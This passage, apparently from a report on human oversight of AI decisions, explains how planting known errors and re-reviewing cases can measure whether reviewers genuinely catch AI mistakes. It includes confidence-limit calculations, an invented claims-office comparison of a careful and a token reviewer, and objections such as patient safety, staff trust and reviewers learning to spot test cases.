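Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of errors, the chance of catching *k* in a row is (1 − *m*)^*k*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which Lijo uses in the same way to set a limit on an AI system's error rate:

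highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), or roughly 3/*k*

For 60 errors caught out of 60, the limit is 4.9%.

Measuring each reviewer separately on each type of case takes far more planted errors. Eight reviewers and three types of case make 24 combinations, which would take 720 planted errors at 30 each or 2,400 at 100 each. If each reviewer handles 800 cases a month and 1% of them are planted, reaching 30 errors per type would take about 11 months, and reaching 100 just over three years. Combining all the reviewers' results would give 64 errors a month, but it could hide a reviewer who misses most of them. If seven reviewers catch 90% of errors and one catches 10%, the average is still 80%.

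Comparing reviewers also takes many planted errors. A test needs about 200 per person to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 90% from one of 80%. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, took an average of 125 false images per screener in a half-year period. A reliability of 0.8, the recommended minimum when results have consequences for individuals, took 214, and 0.9 took 481. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, an earlier study, also recommends allowing for differences in image difficulty.

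### A monitoring example

In this invented example, two people at a claims office each review 8,000 AI decisions in a year. Both average 55 seconds per claim and override 1%. The office breaks down their review times by type of claim and has a colleague re-review all their overrides and a random sample of 400 approvals from each. It also plants the same 30 errors in each person's work, 20 in simple claims and 10 in disputed ones, along with 30 correct test cases.

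| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 7,600 | 4,000 |
| Disputed claims | 400 | 4,000 |
| Average time, simple claims | 20 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Average time, disputed claims | 12 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Justified overrides | 52 of 80 | 3 of 80 |
| Errors in re-reviewed approvals | 0 of 400 | 11 of 400 |
| Planted errors caught | 27 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Correct test cases rejected | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

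Reviewer A's average review time is short because most of A's claims are simple, and A spends much longer on disputed ones. Most of A's overrides are justified, and A catches nearly all the planted errors.

Reviewer B provides only token review. B spends hardly any longer on a disputed claim than on a simple one, which Mitchell and colleagues consider a sign of fading attention. If 2.75% of B's approvals are wrong, B let through about 218 errors in the year and stopped three, a catch rate of 1.4%. B also rejected about 1% of the correct decisions, so B's overrides are close to random. A minimum review time of 30 seconds would flag most of A's simple claims and might flag none of B's.

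Re-review alone would not have cleared A, because finding no errors in 400 approvals is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.75%, or 59 missed errors in the year. At that rate, A could have caught as few as 47% of errors. The planted errors raise that lower limit to about 73%, provided they are as hard to find as real ones.

A third reviewer might spend 12 minutes on each disputed claim and still miss most planted errors. That would suggest poor training or missing documents rather than a token review, and giving the reviewer more time would probably not help.

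### Objections to planted errors

Patient safety is the most serious concern in a clinic. A planted error could be released if the mechanism meant to block it fails, and time spent on a fictitious patient delays a real one. Reviewers who expect more errors may also reject more correct outputs. At airports, a screener who learns that a suspicious item was not planted may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Evans and colleagues avoided some of these risks by using scans that radiologists read hours or days after the appointment. An emergency department would be a much worse place for such a test, and re-reviewing finished cases there would be safer.

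Testing staff without their knowledge could also damage trust. Evans and colleagues had written consent from the radiologists and approval from an ethics board, although the radiologists did not know which cases were planted. Airport screeners know that the system monitors them. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets because they thought a real clinic could not deceive its radiologists. An organisation can tell staff that it plants errors without saying which ones they are, though staff may then be more careful than usual.

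Planting errors in 1% of cases adds little to reviewers' workload, but someone has to write the errors and keep replacing them. Re-review can take much more time. At reviewer A's pace, checking reviewer B's 400 approvals would take about 41 hours, because half of them would be disputed claims.

If the test cases look artificial, reviewers may learn to spot them and check everything else less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues warn that any such measure can become a target. Occasionally re-reviewing real cases would help reveal the problem, since a reviewer who recognises planted errors would still miss real ones.

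Using the scores for discipline gives reviewers a strong reason to learn to recognise the tests. Mitchell and colleagues call this kind of monitoring workplace surveillance and suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

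Small tests are too unreliable to justify penalties. If the pass mark is 24 out of 30, a reviewer whose true detection rate is 85% will fail about 15% of the time. Even the airport often had too little data to judge individual screeners. In the last half-year of the study, 82% of them had seen too few false images for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8.
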